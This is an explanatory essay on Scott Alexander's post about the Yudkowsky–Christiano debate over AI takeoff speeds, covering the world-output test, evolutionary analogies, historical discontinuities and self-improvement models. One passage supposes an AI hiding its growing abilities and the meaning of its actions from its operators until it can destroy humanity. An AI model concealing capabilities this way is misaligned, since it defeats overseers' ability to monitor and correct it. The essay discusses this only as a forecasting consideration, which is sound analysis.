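# Scott Alexander's "Yudkowsky Contra Christiano on AI Takeoff Speeds"

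## The post, the two positions and the world-output test

Scott Alexander published the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 4 April 2022. In it he summarises and judges a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over whether advanced AI will transform the world gradually or all at once. Both men use "takeoff" for the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. The speed of takeoff affects how much warning people will get and who will be able to act on it.

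Alexander (full name Scott Alexander Siskind) is a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and thinks advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. Christiano led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he runs again today.

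Before Christiano joined the dispute, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008 (Haggstrom, 2013). The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*; "foom" is their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky expected the transition to take between a few hours and a few years. Hanson expected it to take decades, with one invention building on another as in the Industrial Revolution and no single moment at which the change happened. He also thought the first human-level machines would be uploaded human brains. Alexander considers Hanson's position less relevant than it was, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano took up the gradualist case in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds".

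Yudkowsky commented on that essay section by section in a chat channel on 14 September 2021, before the two men talked directly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) released the transcript that November. Alexander drew on it and on several other posts and comment threads, and he warns that he tells the story as if it had all happened at once. Some passages that he introduces with "Paul answers" come from the 2018 essay Yudkowsky was criticizing, so they were written before the criticisms they appear to answer.

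### What "slow" and "fast" mean

Christiano predicts that world output, the total value of goods and services produced in the world, will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff. He also predicts that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling, or the end of the world, comes without a four-year doubling before it.

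"Slow" is a confusing name for this. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) presents Christiano's scale alongside an older one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. Alexander returned to the problem in a later post, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who considers "slow" a misnomer. Alexander compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous at every point but would be dangerous to ski down.

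Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, which Alexander had not realised until the two of them spoke. In an online discussion of the debate, Christiano put the figure at about 30%, with 10 to 20% for the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, judged that Yudkowsky would put the chance of a slow takeoff far below 30%.

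If output doubles in T years at a steady rate, annual growth is 2^(1/T) − 1. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in eight years requires annual growth of 9%, doubling in four requires 19%, and doubling in one requires 100%. The forecast therefore requires several years of growth averaging at least 19% before any year of 100% growth.

Alexander loosely describes a slow takeoff as a "gradual exponential curve". An exponential curve has a constant doubling time, so an economy that kept growing at 2.8% a year would never double in four years, let alone in one. Christiano expects the growth rate itself to climb. His claim is about how steeply it climbs, not whether it climbs smoothly. Two invented paths show the difference. Both start from an output of 100 at the beginning of 2031, after a long spell of 3% growth. The growth rate doubles every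 year on path A and quadruples every year on path B.

| Year | Growth, path A | Output at year's end, path A | Growth, path B | Output at year's end, path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2032 | 6% | 109 | 12% | 115 |
| 2033 | 12% | 122 | 48% | 171 |
| 2034 | 24% | 152 | 192% | 499 |
| 2035 | 48% | 224 | | |
| 2036 | 96% | 440 | | |
| 2037 | 192% | 1,284 | | |

On path A, output rises from 103 at the start of 2032 to 224 at the end of 2035, completing a four-year doubling before 2037, the first calendar year in which output doubles. Path A is therefore a slow takeoff. On path B, output first doubles within a calendar year in 2034. It grows by only 76% over the previous four years, 2030 to 2033, so path B is a fast takeoff. Both paths follow a simple rule with no break, and someone who knew path B's rule in 2033 could have predicted 2034 exactly. A fast takeoff in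 Christiano's sense therefore need not involve a discontinuity, a jump far above what anyone would have predicted from the past trend.

AI Impacts searched estimates of historical world output for failures of the test, meaning periods in which output doubled in n years without having doubled earlier in 4n years or fewer, and found two. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for such early dates are very thin. Christiano had meant to set his threshold beyond any historical precedent. When a commenter pointed to these cases, he conceded the error but said he suspected that better data would make the accelerations look less abrupt.

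### Christiano's reasons, and what follows for preparation

Christiano's basic argument is that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so it usually comes first, and that a somewhat worse version of something enormously powerful is still powerful enough to matter. He concludes that before any AI system can drive growth of 100% a year, there will be systems that can drive growth of perhaps 50%. In the 2018 essay, he estimated that the gap between the two would likely be years, rather than months or decades.

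Christiano's case rests partly on investors' incentives. If somebody can raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world, and to earn the profits in the meantime. It would be surprising for such a large opportunity to go unused in a field where everyone is looking for them.

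Christiano also appeals to the history of technology. Alexander says that Christiano gives few specifics and adds some of his own, including a chart of British output on which the Industrial Revolution is barely visible. Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to gradual progress. This history is better evidence that big jumps are rare than that AI will not be one of them, and much of the rest of the debate is about whether AI is an exception. The best-known proposed exception is the step from chimpanzees to humans.

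The two forecasts call for different preparations. In a slow takeoff, as Alexander describes it, everyone can see that something enormous is under way before it becomes dangerous. Researchers can experiment on AIs slightly below human level and correct their mistakes, and governments have time to get involved. But no single actor controls the outcome, which depends on the usual messy political and economic competition. In a fast takeoff, the conventional view would still be that transformative AI was thirty years away when it arrived. Researchers would need to have worked out how to make it safe in advance, without trial and error. But whoever built it first would have complete control over the process and could bypass governments. Alexander advises that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right beforehand and the more they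 should work on the capacity to steer governments and companies.

Christiano likes to say that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky objected in their dialogue that "sooner" is true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that the date of that arrival is itself in dispute. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects at a later date than he does.

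### Objections to output as the measure

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's forecast is wrong, and he also thinks output is a poor thing to forecast. His first objection is that regulation can keep AI's abilities from affecting output. An AI may be able to drive cars years before a government lets it, and Alexander reports him as saying, seriously, that AI could end the world before self-driving cars go on sale to ordinary people. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky adds that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time, since bureaucracy takes up the rest. Flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. If governments badly wanted to double output, he says, they could open their borders and permit more housing, but they do neither. An AI able to kill everyone would not need government approval to do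 so, so regulation would hold back the early, useful systems without stopping the dangerous one.

Christiano answers in the 2018 essay that deployment times will shrink as AI becomes more powerful. He argues that today's AI is slow to put to use, very powerful AI will be quick, and there will be systems in between. This is plausible for software that firms can adopt without outside approval, but less so for housing or medicine, where the delay does not depend much on how good the product is.

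A capable AI might also conceal what it can do. Alexander imagines one with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and that thinks it needs 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to appear harmless for a year. During that year growth is lower than the AI's real ability would imply, and then the world ends. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions will do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but one that is certain it can hide everything can act. Crossing that threshold takes only a small gain in ability but completely changes the AI's behaviour. Yudkowsky also mentions that the people running a project might keep quiet about a powerful but unfinished system to avoid unwelcome attention. Alexander leaves this out, although it requires much less of the AI.

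Both complaints rest on Yudkowsky's view of how output behaves. Christiano had described the fast scenario as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% until everybody falls over dead, with no year of 3,000% growth ever appearing in the statistics. He argues that world output tends to return to its track after a disturbance, and that so many separate people and rules hold it there that steady output is weak evidence about what is happening in a laboratory. He was willing to accept Christiano's wording if an AI's consumption of the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling.

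Bensinger listed what a slow takeoff would need on this view. AI that could double the economy must be possible before superintelligence is, and must then not lead to superintelligence for four years. Companies must choose to build it and apply it widely, and regulators must let them. Multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain conditions gives a low number, but these conditions are not independent, because an AI that could double the economy would give companies and governments strong reasons to remove the obstacles.

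Yudkowsky doesn't think the result matters much. He described a world that would pass the test, in which a group uses language-generating AI to persuade voters to open borders and allow construction, output doubles in four years, and a more advanced AI then kills everyone. His comment was "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES."

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of AI Impacts' historical check, made a more systematic case against using output. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI brings about both faster growth and the point of no return, but with different delays, and he sees no particular reason for them to coincide. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers but might be affordable as the secret strategist of a political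 faction. Rival powers might also hoard their best systems instead of selling them. His historical parallel is European colonialism. European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not accelerate much until about 1850. Christiano disputed the parallel. By his figures, the population of the United Kingdom was already growing at 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14% in the previous five centuries, so anyone looking at the right country could have seen the acceleration.

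The world-output test also has a purely statistical problem. Statisticians use prices to compare output across years, and the goods that stay expensive come to dominate the comparison. Suppose a fixed basket of goods costs $100 and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55. If AI made that half ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket would cost just over $50, which is nearly the same figure for a very different technology.

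Christiano replies that critics of this kind can propose a better test. "If you can't propose anything, I'm skeptical," he told Yudkowsky in an exchange Alexander quotes. He offered to make gradualist predictions about the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or its scores on existing benchmarks. The challenge has some force against Yudkowsky, whose forecast of normality followed by sudden death gives an observer almost nothing to check in the meantime. Kokotajlo did propose an alternative, which is to call a takeoff slow to the extent that smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, the important AIs differ from one another, people are alarmed, many projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange. These criteria are closer to what people want to know, but he accepts that nobody could settle a bet with them. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano was not persuaded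 and still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products would go from design to use far faster than earlier products had.

### "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally"

Alexander's announcement of the winner means that opinion still favoured Christiano after the debate but had moved towards Yudkowsky. He cites two figures. The first is the forecast for *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus that uses Christiano's test word for word. When Alexander wrote, forecasters gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance, down about 4 points since the debate. The second is from a survey by LessWrong user Rafael Harth, who asked readers of the dialogue where they stood before and after reading it, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). The median went from 5 to 7.

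Alexander calls the two results similar, and both did shift toward Yudkowsky, but their final levels differ. Harth's readers ended at a median of 7, well on Yudkowsky's side of the scale, so they favoured his position as well as moving toward it. Only the Metaculus figure supports the first half of the verdict.

Neither figure tests the arguments. Harth's 35 respondents had finished a very long transcript and chosen to answer, and their mean moved less than the median, from 5.2 to 6.06. One participant in the discussion observed that Christiano made almost no arguments in the dialogue while Yudkowsky made many, which could explain the shift regardless of who was right. The 4-point drop on Metaculus might have many causes. The site does not plan to resolve the question until 2050, and forecasters who think everyone will die before the doubling cannot expect to receive credit for that prediction.

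Near the end of the post, Alexander cites Raemon, a LessWrong commenter who thought some people were using Christiano's view as an excuse to believe in a more comfortable future. Raemon didn't find a slow takeoff more comfortable. Some safety plans depend on a "pivotal act", one decisive step that would stop anybody else from building a dangerous AI, and in a slow takeoff the world may have changed too much for such a plan by the time anyone can carry it out. Simple AI systems running out of control could also kill everyone before a self-improving one exists, and people who dealt with those systems would still face the self-improving one afterwards. Alexander concludes that people with ideas for coping with either kind of takeoff should pursue them, and should worry about which kind is more likely only when work on one would take effort away from the other.

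## The chimpanzee comparison and the other analogies

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence that AI capabilities could jump is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Natural selection adds genes a few at a time, so he infers that few genes separate the two brains. Those genes spread because they helped their carriers chip flint handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another. Nothing selected human ancestors for physics or metallurgy, yet their descendants' brains could handle both. He concludes that some small changes to a mind's design bring very large gains in ability across many subjects at once. AI developers are also searching through possible designs for minds, and they might come across such a change too.

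Alexander writes that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but that only the second produced a species able to conquer the world. Published figures are close to his. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 6.4 billion neurons in a rhesus monkey's brain and 86 billion in a human's, and the usual estimate for a chimpanzee is 28 billion. These figures make the two steps factors of about 4.4 and 3.1, which slightly helps Yudkowsky, since the step with the enormous consequences was the smaller one. But none of these three living species descends from another, so the figures don't show when or how quickly neuron counts rose in human ancestors.

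Alexander also converts evolutionary time into AI time. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago. If the relevant history began in the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, those seven million years are 1.4% of it. Alexander dates AI research from 1955, so it was 67 years old in 2022. On the same scale, human-level AI would follow chimpanzee-level AI by 1.4% of 67 years, or about eleven months. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

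Alexander calls this comparison "very very unlikely and forced", because it works only if evolution and AI research move through their respective histories at the same speed. The answer also depends on where the count begins. Starting from the origin of life, about 3.8 billion years ago, shrinks the eleven months to about six weeks. The seven million years also included *Homo erectus*, which probably had language but no mathematics, and which spread across most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. That looks more like Christiano's pattern of a partial version with a partial effect than comparing only the two living species would suggest.

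### Overhang

Christiano admits that the comparison is awkward for him. He replies that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that were good at being chimpanzees, which takes little science or technology. Simple changes that would have made them much better at science or technology could therefore go unmade for millions of years. Alexander calls this an overhang, a capability within easy reach that stays unused because nothing has been selecting for it. Once circumstances changed so that a little more intelligence helped human ancestors survive, the easy gains came quickly. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so Christiano expects them to take the easy gains as they appear, and usefulness to rise more steadily.

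Alexander gives the example of a company that has never had a sales department. Its engineers keep designing better products, but it sells almost none of them. When the chief executive finally creates a sales department, sales go from near zero to millions overnight. An outsider would see a sudden leap in ability, but it happened only because the executive had ignored an obvious source of profit for years.

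Christiano also argues that the human case should change anyone's view by only a limited amount. Suppose a gradualist would have said beforehand that an overhang leading to a jump like the human one had probability q. Then the jump had a probability of at least q even if intelligence improves smoothly whenever something selects for it. If intelligence is inherently jumpy, as the rival theory holds, the jump's probability was at most 1. Seeing the jump can therefore multiply the odds of the rival theory by at most 1/q. If q is one half, someone who gave that theory a 20% chance should raise it to no more than 33%. Yudkowsky doubts that q is large. He says that theories that explain away the few inconvenient data points often don't deserve a high prior probability.

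Yudkowsky mainly replies that evolution didn't select humans for science or technology either, yet they generalised to both from making handaxes. He grants that the curve should look somewhat different when people deliberately aim for generality, and he thought the AI systems of 2021 already had a wide, shallow generality unlike any animal's. But he denies that this leads to the curve Christiano needs, where an AI with most of a human's depth and breadth arrives well before one with all of it and has perhaps a tenth of the effect. He thinks Christiano shows that the human case might not carry over to AI, then goes back to assuming smooth progress by default without deriving it from anything.

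Human evolution shows that small changes to a brain can have very large effects, but it leaves open whether AI research will start from anything like a chimpanzee's brain, and whether less general systems will transform the economy first. Christiano's reply shows that a jump in human achievements doesn't imply a jump in whatever selection was acting on. It is weakest in assuming that developers select for the same abilities that make AI dangerous. Companies train for what customers will pay for, and an ability that nobody pays for or measures could build up as an overhang. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a fast takeoff would be very likely in a similar case, where people refused, for unrelated reasons, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

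Alexander sides with Christiano here and concludes that the comparison should count as weak evidence. He adds that Yudkowsky keeps bringing up chimpanzees even though his own 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recommends reasoning about how AI works over arguing from analogies. This is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees mostly as evidence about which minds are possible, and they can still be evidence of that even if the timescales of human evolution and AI progress are unrelated.

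### Brain size, culture and training

On 21 September 2021, a week after their first conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed what had changed in the human brain. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI timelines, joined them. Christiano thought humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in the number of neurons, along with other changes already under way in primates. Brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, and chimpanzees are exceptionally clever animals. He therefore thought that whatever makes humans special had probably begun before humans and chimpanzees split.

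Yudkowsky answered that if more neurons were enough, larger animals could have supported them more easily. Elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones, and the large dinosaurs had plenty of time to evolve bigger brains. He inferred that human ancestors had better algorithms, which made extra neurons worth having. When Cotra pressed him, he conceded that his argument didn't require those algorithms to have appeared after the split from chimpanzees, though he expected that many had. This somewhat weakens the claim that the last small step was the special one. He also agreed that the question matters for AI, because if evolution had just added more of the same, with predictable gains, intelligence would be less frightening than he thinks it is.

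The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers another explanation, based on culture, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people owe most of their power to knowledge inherited from others, and that culture and larger brains drove each other's growth. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster who commented on the dialogue, concluded from this that an AI slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would join the human economy rather than found its own civilisation. He reasoned that a species that can accumulate knowledge at all soon leaves behind every species that can't, but that getting slightly better at it brings no second jump of that kind. The AI's advantage might be larger, though, since another commenter pointed out that most limits on human learning are biological. People age, sleep and die, and can't run several copies of themselves.

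Quintin Pope's *Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) argues that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, because genes don't carry it. Culture let human ancestors pass on what they learned, so their progress sped up from the pace of genetic change to the pace of learning. Pope sees no such bottleneck to remove in AI, since developers adjust the network directly and the training data already contain much of human culture. This is a good reason not to expect the human jump to repeat itself, but it is limited reassurance, because an AI system that forgets what it works out in use could speed up for much the same reason if it acquired a way to retain what it learns.

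### Reference classes and the "secret sauce"

"Reference class tennis" is an old name for an argument in which each side answers the other's analogy with one of its own. One side might say AI takeoff will be slow because the Industrial Revolution was slow, and the other that it will be fast because nuclear bombs went from impossible to city-destroying in a day. Alexander jokingly adds that AI will be slow because turtles are slow and, like computers, have hard shells. He thinks Yudkowsky and Christiano both try to avoid this kind of argument but don't entirely succeed.

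Many of Yudkowsky's examples involve what both sides call a "secret sauce", an ingredient without which nothing works. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, and they didn't do it by quadrupling the wingspan of a failed one. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted protein shapes far better than specialists expected by combining techniques that had mostly existed separately. For Christiano's side, Alexander lists chess engines, computers, ships, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions and world output.

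Christiano expects individual AI projects to start working suddenly when somebody finds a missing trick, but he doesn't expect this of the leading projects, which will already have made the easy gains. He also thinks inventions tend to be unimportant when they first appear. The Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and as it got better, aviation became an industry in which many people competed to make small improvements.

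AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the example Yudkowsky and Christiano examined most closely. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the following March. Before DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 30% chance that a program would beat a top player in 2016.

Christiano compared AlphaGo with the earlier trend, in which Go programs improved by about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015. A stone is roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur grades. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the programs of 2012, which is close to the trend. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, departed much further from it in 2017. It was rated about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, which rates players by their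 results against one another. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that was 16 years' progress in five. Faster hardware accounts for at least two of the extra eleven years, and games between versions of one program exaggerate rating differences. Christiano first estimated the lead at five or six years, but his final best guess was ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump over earlier Go programs to money, since individual programmers had written most of those programs before a large laboratory took up the problem. He does not expect a similar jump in a field where companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars, although he says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky replies that a well-funded field can still neglect some problems.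 Companies were already spending billions on "Better Software" in 2015, he argues, but no comparable team was using that money to build a rival to AlphaGo. He thinks the dangerous system might likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected to drawing a trend line through AlphaGo. The earlier programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by sampling many possible continuations of the game. Gwern wrote that this method had stagnated, and that programs using it alone still couldn't approach human champions in 2021. The trend continued only because somebody found a new method. Alexander accepts this but doesn't think it refutes Christiano's claim, since progress can be predictable even when it depends on particular people having particular ideas. That defence is more convincing for a field where many groups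 are looking for the next method than for Go before DeepMind arrived.

### Counting past jumps

AI Impacts (2015) tried to go beyond examples by counting discontinuities in 38 measures of technological progress, in a study that its researchers updated until 2021. They extended each past trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. They counted more than ten years as a discontinuity and more than a hundred as a large one. A discontinuity was "robust" if it fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The researchers found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the measures. Fourteen of these, in 12 measures, were both large and robust.

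*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports large, robust jumps in 12 of 38 measures (32%). It traces them to ten events, since one event can break several records. These include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. The researchers deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat their rates, including this one, as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

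Several of the jumps shrink or vanish under a different measure or a different assumption about the trend:

| Event | Jump | What makes it look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 years in the speed of a short message | Ships were faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 years in ship size | 11 to 13 years if the earlier trend was hyperbolic, with growth itself accelerating |
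| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | No jump of over ten years in airspeed records until 1956 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive | No clear gain in energy for the money, though the evidence is weak |

The transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Grace notes that the Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Planes improved year by year, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then planes were about four times as fast as the liners. If AI must pass a similar threshold before it can do something dangerous, the effects of years of gradual improvement could appear all at once.

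Nuclear weapons are Yudkowsky's best example of a sudden jump. By Grace's figures, a thousand years of work on explosives raised their power per unit of weight from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. A 1945 nuclear bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Christiano calls this the outer limit of what is plausible for AI, and points out that the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop. In a LessWrong discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, participants disagreed about how much of the suddenness came from physics. One thought it a mistake to credit the chain reaction alone, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was part of the achievement. Another rejected this and objected to forcing patterns onto the history of technology.

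The chess results support Christiano, because AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018. The breakdown by type of measure also supports his view that jumps are rarer in the things people care about most. Discontinuities appeared in 13 of the 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the height of a building, but in only two of the six that stood in for a product's overall performance, and neither of those was large. Six measures is a small sample, however.

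Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, estimated how often technologies in general jump at 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the figure for AI might be as low as 5%, because researchers have worked on AI for 60 years and may already have found the easy improvements, and because a jump right around human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point. Shah also saw nothing in AI comparable to the entirely new physics behind the nuclear bomb. He suspected that Yudkowsky saw a comparable difference in kind between general intelligence and what neural networks do, and that this might explain much of the disagreement.

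## Self-improvement and smooth trends: can steady progress end in a jump?

Unlike steamships and explosives, AI systems can help design their successors, which can then help more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called its possible result an "intelligence explosion". Alexander thinks self-improvement is what Yudkowsky most wants to argue about.

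In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) questioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's expectation that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would keep its pace even after machines became superintelligent. Yudkowsky imagined researchers whose minds ran a million times as fast as a human's, so that they did a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He thought they would no longer need eighteen months to produce the next generation of hardware, because that interval only reflects how much thought people currently put into the problem.

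*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the new doubling time as 0.000015 years, which is ten times too long, because 1.5 years divided by a million is 0.0000015 years, or about 47 seconds. Neither figure is a forecast. Alexander notes that other inputs would limit the pace by then, and factories and experiments would not speed up just because thinking did. Yudkowsky also expects better thinking to matter more than faster thinking.

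### Mediocre before great

Christiano agrees that using powerful AI to develop better AI will lead to runaway growth. He doesn't think this growth will start with a jump, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. In the 2021 chat, he asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it can double its abilities in ten seconds. He expected AI to overtake them when it was about as fast as they were, and thought the next doubling of its impact would take roughly a year.

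Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear reactors, where a tiny difference in the neutron multiplication factor can decide whether a reaction dies out or explodes. The factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If 1,000 neutrons multiply by 0.999 in each generation, about 0.05 remain after 10,000 generations, which means the reaction has almost certainly died out. If they multiply by 1.001, there are about 22 million.

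The arithmetic is correct, but how sudden the change feels depends on the length of a generation. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. That takes 0.07 seconds if a generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, and 58 years if it lasts a month. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of AI development. Just above the threshold, improvements reinforce one another so weakly that an observer might see only ordinary acceleration. This fits Christiano's view, since nothing dramatic happens at the threshold, but people could therefore cross it without noticing.

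Alexander found the reactor example confusing. He saw nothing in AI that corresponds to losing neutrons, so any AI that can consistently improve itself seemed to him already above the threshold. He preferred a thought experiment in which Elon Musk replaces his brain with a computer of equal ability, becomes immortal, and shuts himself away to improve its algorithms. Suppose his first breakthrough takes a year and raises his IQ by one point. The second might take longer, because he has already made the easiest discovery, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion requires the gains in intelligence to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the discoveries.

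In Burtsev's model, an improvement in AI makes later research more productive, but each advance also makes the next one harder. This growing difficulty is the loss that Alexander couldn't find. The two effects balance at the threshold. An AI below the threshold can therefore keep improving itself, but each gain is smaller or slower than the last.

Alexander suggests why Yudkowsky expects the gains from self-improvement to easily outweigh any opposing effects. An AI as clever as Musk could be run on more hardware the next day and become twice as clever, long before Musk would have had his first breakthrough. Discoveries may also increase far more than proportionally with intelligence. If only people with an IQ of 100 had ever done mathematics, the mathematician Terence Tao might advance the field by centuries in a very short time.

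Yudkowsky also disputes how long the mediocre stage would last. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to barely being able to build AI. He compares that period to a month of AI development, or possibly an hour. On the scale Alexander used for chimpanzees, 10,000 years comes to about twelve hours, but the scale is no more reliable here than it was there.

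Alexander, arguing on Christiano's behalf, describes AI research as a product of human and AI labour. Even a weak AI contributes if it helps a researcher program faster. As AI improves, the human time needed for each breakthrough falls gradually, reaching a thousandth of an hour before it reaches zero, so the last step changes little. Yudkowsky might answer that no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. Alexander doubts this, because there are probably laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. Yudkowsky might also say that AI will pass through the intermediate levels in days. Alexander thinks this requires a large gap in which better technology brings no benefit, and he sees no particular evidence for one.

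Under the labour model, progress can still end abruptly. If AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, automating 90% of the work makes research 10 times as fast, 99% makes it 100 times as fast, and 99.9% makes it 1,000 times as fast. If the automated share rose by the same number of percentage points each year, almost all the acceleration would come at the end.

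### How a gradual curve ends

Christiano's own scenario also ends abruptly. In the chat, he imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after three. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the series 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24 months. Research would be eight times as fast after 21 months, and infinitely many more doublings would have to happen in the remaining three months.

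Running the series backwards adds a 24-month doubling and, before that, a 48-month one. If world output followed this pattern, it would double over four years, then two, then one. That is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though output would mathematically reach infinity only eight years after the start of the four-year doubling.

No real process could complete such a series. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces a version of it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers speeding up the computers they ran on. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop (the generation time) shrinks towards zero quickly enough. For example, if each trip must take at least a week, growth can still be faster than exponential but can never become infinite. He thinks a plausible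 course is steady exponential growth at human speed, an acceleration as AI shortens the loop, much faster exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally a plateau.

### Measuring the returns to research

Yudkowsky's 2013 report proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves, so people could see which historical observations would count against them. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a model of this kind, which Alexander reviewed in 2023. The model ranks AI systems by the computing power needed to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

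One of Davidson's examples shows why the last stage is so fast. Suppose 20,000 researchers currently double the quality of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If a doubling is 100 times harder by the time human-level AI arrives, it will take 4 million researcher-years. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running one, so a tenth of the training hardware could run about 100 million copies. Dividing the work among them gives two weeks for the first doubling, though Davidson says about a month.

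When Alexander tried different settings in Davidson's model, he found it hard to prevent an explosion by changing one or two. He could prevent one by assuming that large numbers of AI researchers would mostly get in each other's way, or that a few tasks AI couldn't do would hold up everything else. The model can't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky, though, because Davidson assumes that ability rises with adjusted computing power. He allows that somebody might find a new method that makes AI improve much faster, but he doesn't model it.

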